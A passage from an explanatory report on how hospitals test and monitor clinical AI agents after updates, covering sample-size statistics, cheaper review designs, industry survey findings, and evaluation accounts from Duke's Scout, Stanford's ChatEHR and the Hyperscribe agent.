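| Model | The vendor retires the pinned version | Every task |
| Prompt | The hospital adds a rule about allergies | Tasks the rule affects, and a sample of the rest |
| Tool | The laboratory files cultures under a new name | Every task that reads lab results |
| User group | The emergency department gets access | A new sample of that department's requests |
| Nothing known | Three months pass | A new random sample from all users |

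A hospital that adopts a new model may also want to improve its prompts. *AI Assurance*, a strategy paper from the software consultancy Thoughtworks (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), advises testing the new model with the old prompts first. If both change at once and performance drops, the hospital won't be able to tell which change caused it.

### The cost of starting again at every update

As with the questions about blood cultures, if $n$ independent runs produce no serious failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is approximately $3/n$, or about 1% for 300 runs. If the hospital reviews 300 new runs at each of 12 updates a year, the 3,600 reviews take 600 hours at ten minutes each, or about a third of a full-time physician's working year.

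If nurses make 200 requests a day, a bound of 1% still allows for two serious failures every day. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 reviews per update, or 6,000 hours a year.

The runs must also be independent. If the 300 runs consist of ten questions about each of 30 patients, one confusing record could cause errors in all ten answers. With a correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same patient, 300 runs give about as much information as $300/(1+9\times0.1)\approx158$ independent runs, and the bound rises to nearly 2%.

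Even a good agent will often fail such a test. If its true rate of serious failures is 0.2%, it has a 45% chance of at least one in 300 runs. The hospital then has to investigate and perhaps review more cases, so 600 hours is a minimum.

### Cheaper designs

Several designs reduce the work, but each has a drawback. The table assumes that each new review takes ten minutes, and that checking a stored case against an answer physicians have already agreed on takes two minutes.

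| Design | Hours a year | What the hospital gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 300 new cases at each of 12 updates | 600 | |
| The same test at four updates a year | 200 | Early access to improvements |
| 100 requests for orders and 50 others, 12 times | 300 | Precision on ordinary requests |
| 250 stored cases and 50 new ones, 12 times | 200 | Coverage of new kinds of request |
| An automatic grader, with 50 runs checked by physicians, 12 times | 100 | Assurance about failures the grader misses |

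Updating less often is the simplest saving, but it works only while the vendor keeps the old version available.

Risk-based sampling puts more reviews where errors could do the most harm. Suppose 10% of requests lead to a draft order. A random sample of 300 requests would contain only about 30 of these, and if none failed, the upper bound on their failure rate would be nearly 10%. Reviewing 100 draft orders and finding no failures would lower that bound to 3%. But with only 50 reviews of other requests, the bound for all requests would rise from 1% to about 5%. The hospital also has to be right about which requests are risky. A nurse's question about a lab result might look harmless, but a wrong answer could delay treatment.

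Stored cases make it easy to compare versions, but they become less informative as people adjust prompts to pass them. They also go out of date when the hospital changes how it records care. Stanford's team periodically re-extracts some test patients' records and compares them with the stored copies, which can reveal failed data retrieval or changes in documentation. The team also adds cases that clinicians have judged during normal use.

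An automatic grader can assess every run, and physicians can correct its average pass rate by regrading a random sample. They won't learn much about rare failures this way, because a sample of 50 runs will probably contain none. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that graders that are too lenient can create false reassurance, and suggests testing the grader itself in silent mode. A hospital could also insert known errors into old runs and count how many the grader detects, although invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

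Another way to save work is to monitor abilities that many tasks share. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes this for abilities such as putting medical text into plain language. One sample could then cover both discharge instructions and patient letters, but the hospital would be less likely to notice a fault that affects only one of them.

### What organisations say they do

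In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Most of the published results concern 86 surveyed systems that were already in production or on trial.

Only 31 respondents answered the question about how they evaluate these systems. Of those, 74% relied on people to check the outputs, 52% used a language-model judge, and 42% used fixed rules. All the interviewed teams that used a judge also had people review some of its verdicts. Two of these teams sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a random sample of the rest.

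Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and live comparisons of two versions. Some teams had spent months building test cases. Others served clients whose tools and conversations differed too much for a shared test to make sense. A hospital has the same problem with a vendor's general score. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals learned about errors only later, through financial losses or delays for patients.

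Many teams limit what an agent can do instead of trying to prove that it works. In the survey, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One interviewed team let its agent write bug reports but not change the live system. Another kept an old model running alongside a newer one because upgrades could break its agent.

Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through their own networks and AI events, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Developers reported their own practices between April and November 2025, and nobody audited the systems. The study also can't show that human checks made these agents succeed, because it focused on agents that reached users, and failed projects may have used the same checks.

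*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of medical AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch.

### Published accounts from hospitals

Duke University's health system has published one of the most detailed accounts. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, an agent that searches one patient's record over several steps and cites a source for each claim. Unlike the ward agent, Scout doesn't recommend treatment.

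Duke introduced Scout in stages. In a randomised trial in late 2025, it cut task time by 37.6% without a meaningful loss of accuracy. A manual review of 187 claims found no fabrications, which is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to 1.6%. A limited launch overlapped with the trial, and a security review followed. In July 2026, Duke opened Scout to 8,306 eligible accounts, whose holders first had to take a course of about 11 minutes. By early August, 2,635 people had used it for 80,465 tasks.

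Users can save a prompt for reuse, and Duke asks for more evidence as more people use the prompt. The last column shows how high the true failure rate could still be, with 95% confidence, if every test run succeeded.

| Users of the saved prompt | Evidence required | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user checks every output | None |
| About 1 to 5 | Over 85% success on at least 5 cases | 45% |
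| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 runs evaluated | 10% |
| Everyone eligible | Continuing automated checks and audits | Depends on the checks |

Five cases are enough to find a prompt that usually fails, but a prompt that succeeds only 70% of the time still has a 17% chance of passing all five. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. Of 752 saved prompts, only two had completed approval for the whole health system. Saved prompts accounted for just 19% of Scout's tasks, so most tasks fell outside this scheme and depended on users checking the answers.

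At Stanford, about 150 people tried ChatEHR's chat window before the hospital offered it to roughly 7,000 physicians and other practitioners in September 2025. The team estimated that summaries contained an average of 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. By July 2026, ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*. Stanford tells users to verify answers before relying on them, but the published error rates don't show how often users do so.

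Vendors also test changes before release. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, evaluated seven versions of an agent called Hyperscribe, and the median score rose from 84% to 95%. Several of the researchers work for Canvas Medical, which makes the health record software that contains the agent.

### Whether the testing prevents harm

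The best evidence comes from two faults Duke found. In April 2026, clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries noticed that Scout sometimes misread dose descriptions and added up the doses wrongly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Duke told Scout to copy medication details word for word and banned dose calculations, first in that prompt and later for all users.

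In May, testers found that part of the search could fail midway through a task and leave Scout without evidence for its answer. Scout's only check for evidence ran after that part finished, so a failure could in principle have skipped the check and let an unsupported answer through. Duke moved the check to just before the final answer, so that it runs even if an earlier step fails, and added two tests that run before every release.

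Yeh and colleagues report that no output affected by the dose error entered a patient's chart, so testing the prompt probably prevented some errors. But hundreds of people were already using Scout, and some may have run into the same fault with their own prompts. Duke doesn't have a complete record of incidents, and Yeh and colleagues say the effects on safety remain unknown.

The other accounts provide weaker evidence. Stanford measured errors in summaries but not their consequences for patients. Hyperscribe's higher scores show improvement on its developers' tests. Even for Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues did not study whether the locally tuned version reduced deaths.

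A hospital could measure part of the benefit of physician review by planting known errors among the runs that physicians check. If they catch 32 of 40 planted errors, they probably miss about one serious failure in five. If they then find no serious failures in 300 real runs, the upper bound on the serious failure rate is about 1.25%, rather than the 1% that would apply if they caught every failure.

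To find out whether reviews protect patients, a hospital could introduce them on its wards in random order. Independent physicians who don't know which wards have started the reviews could then audit a random sample of patient charts from every ward and count the serious errors that reached patients. The hospital shouldn't compare the number of errors each ward reports, because staff who look harder will find more.
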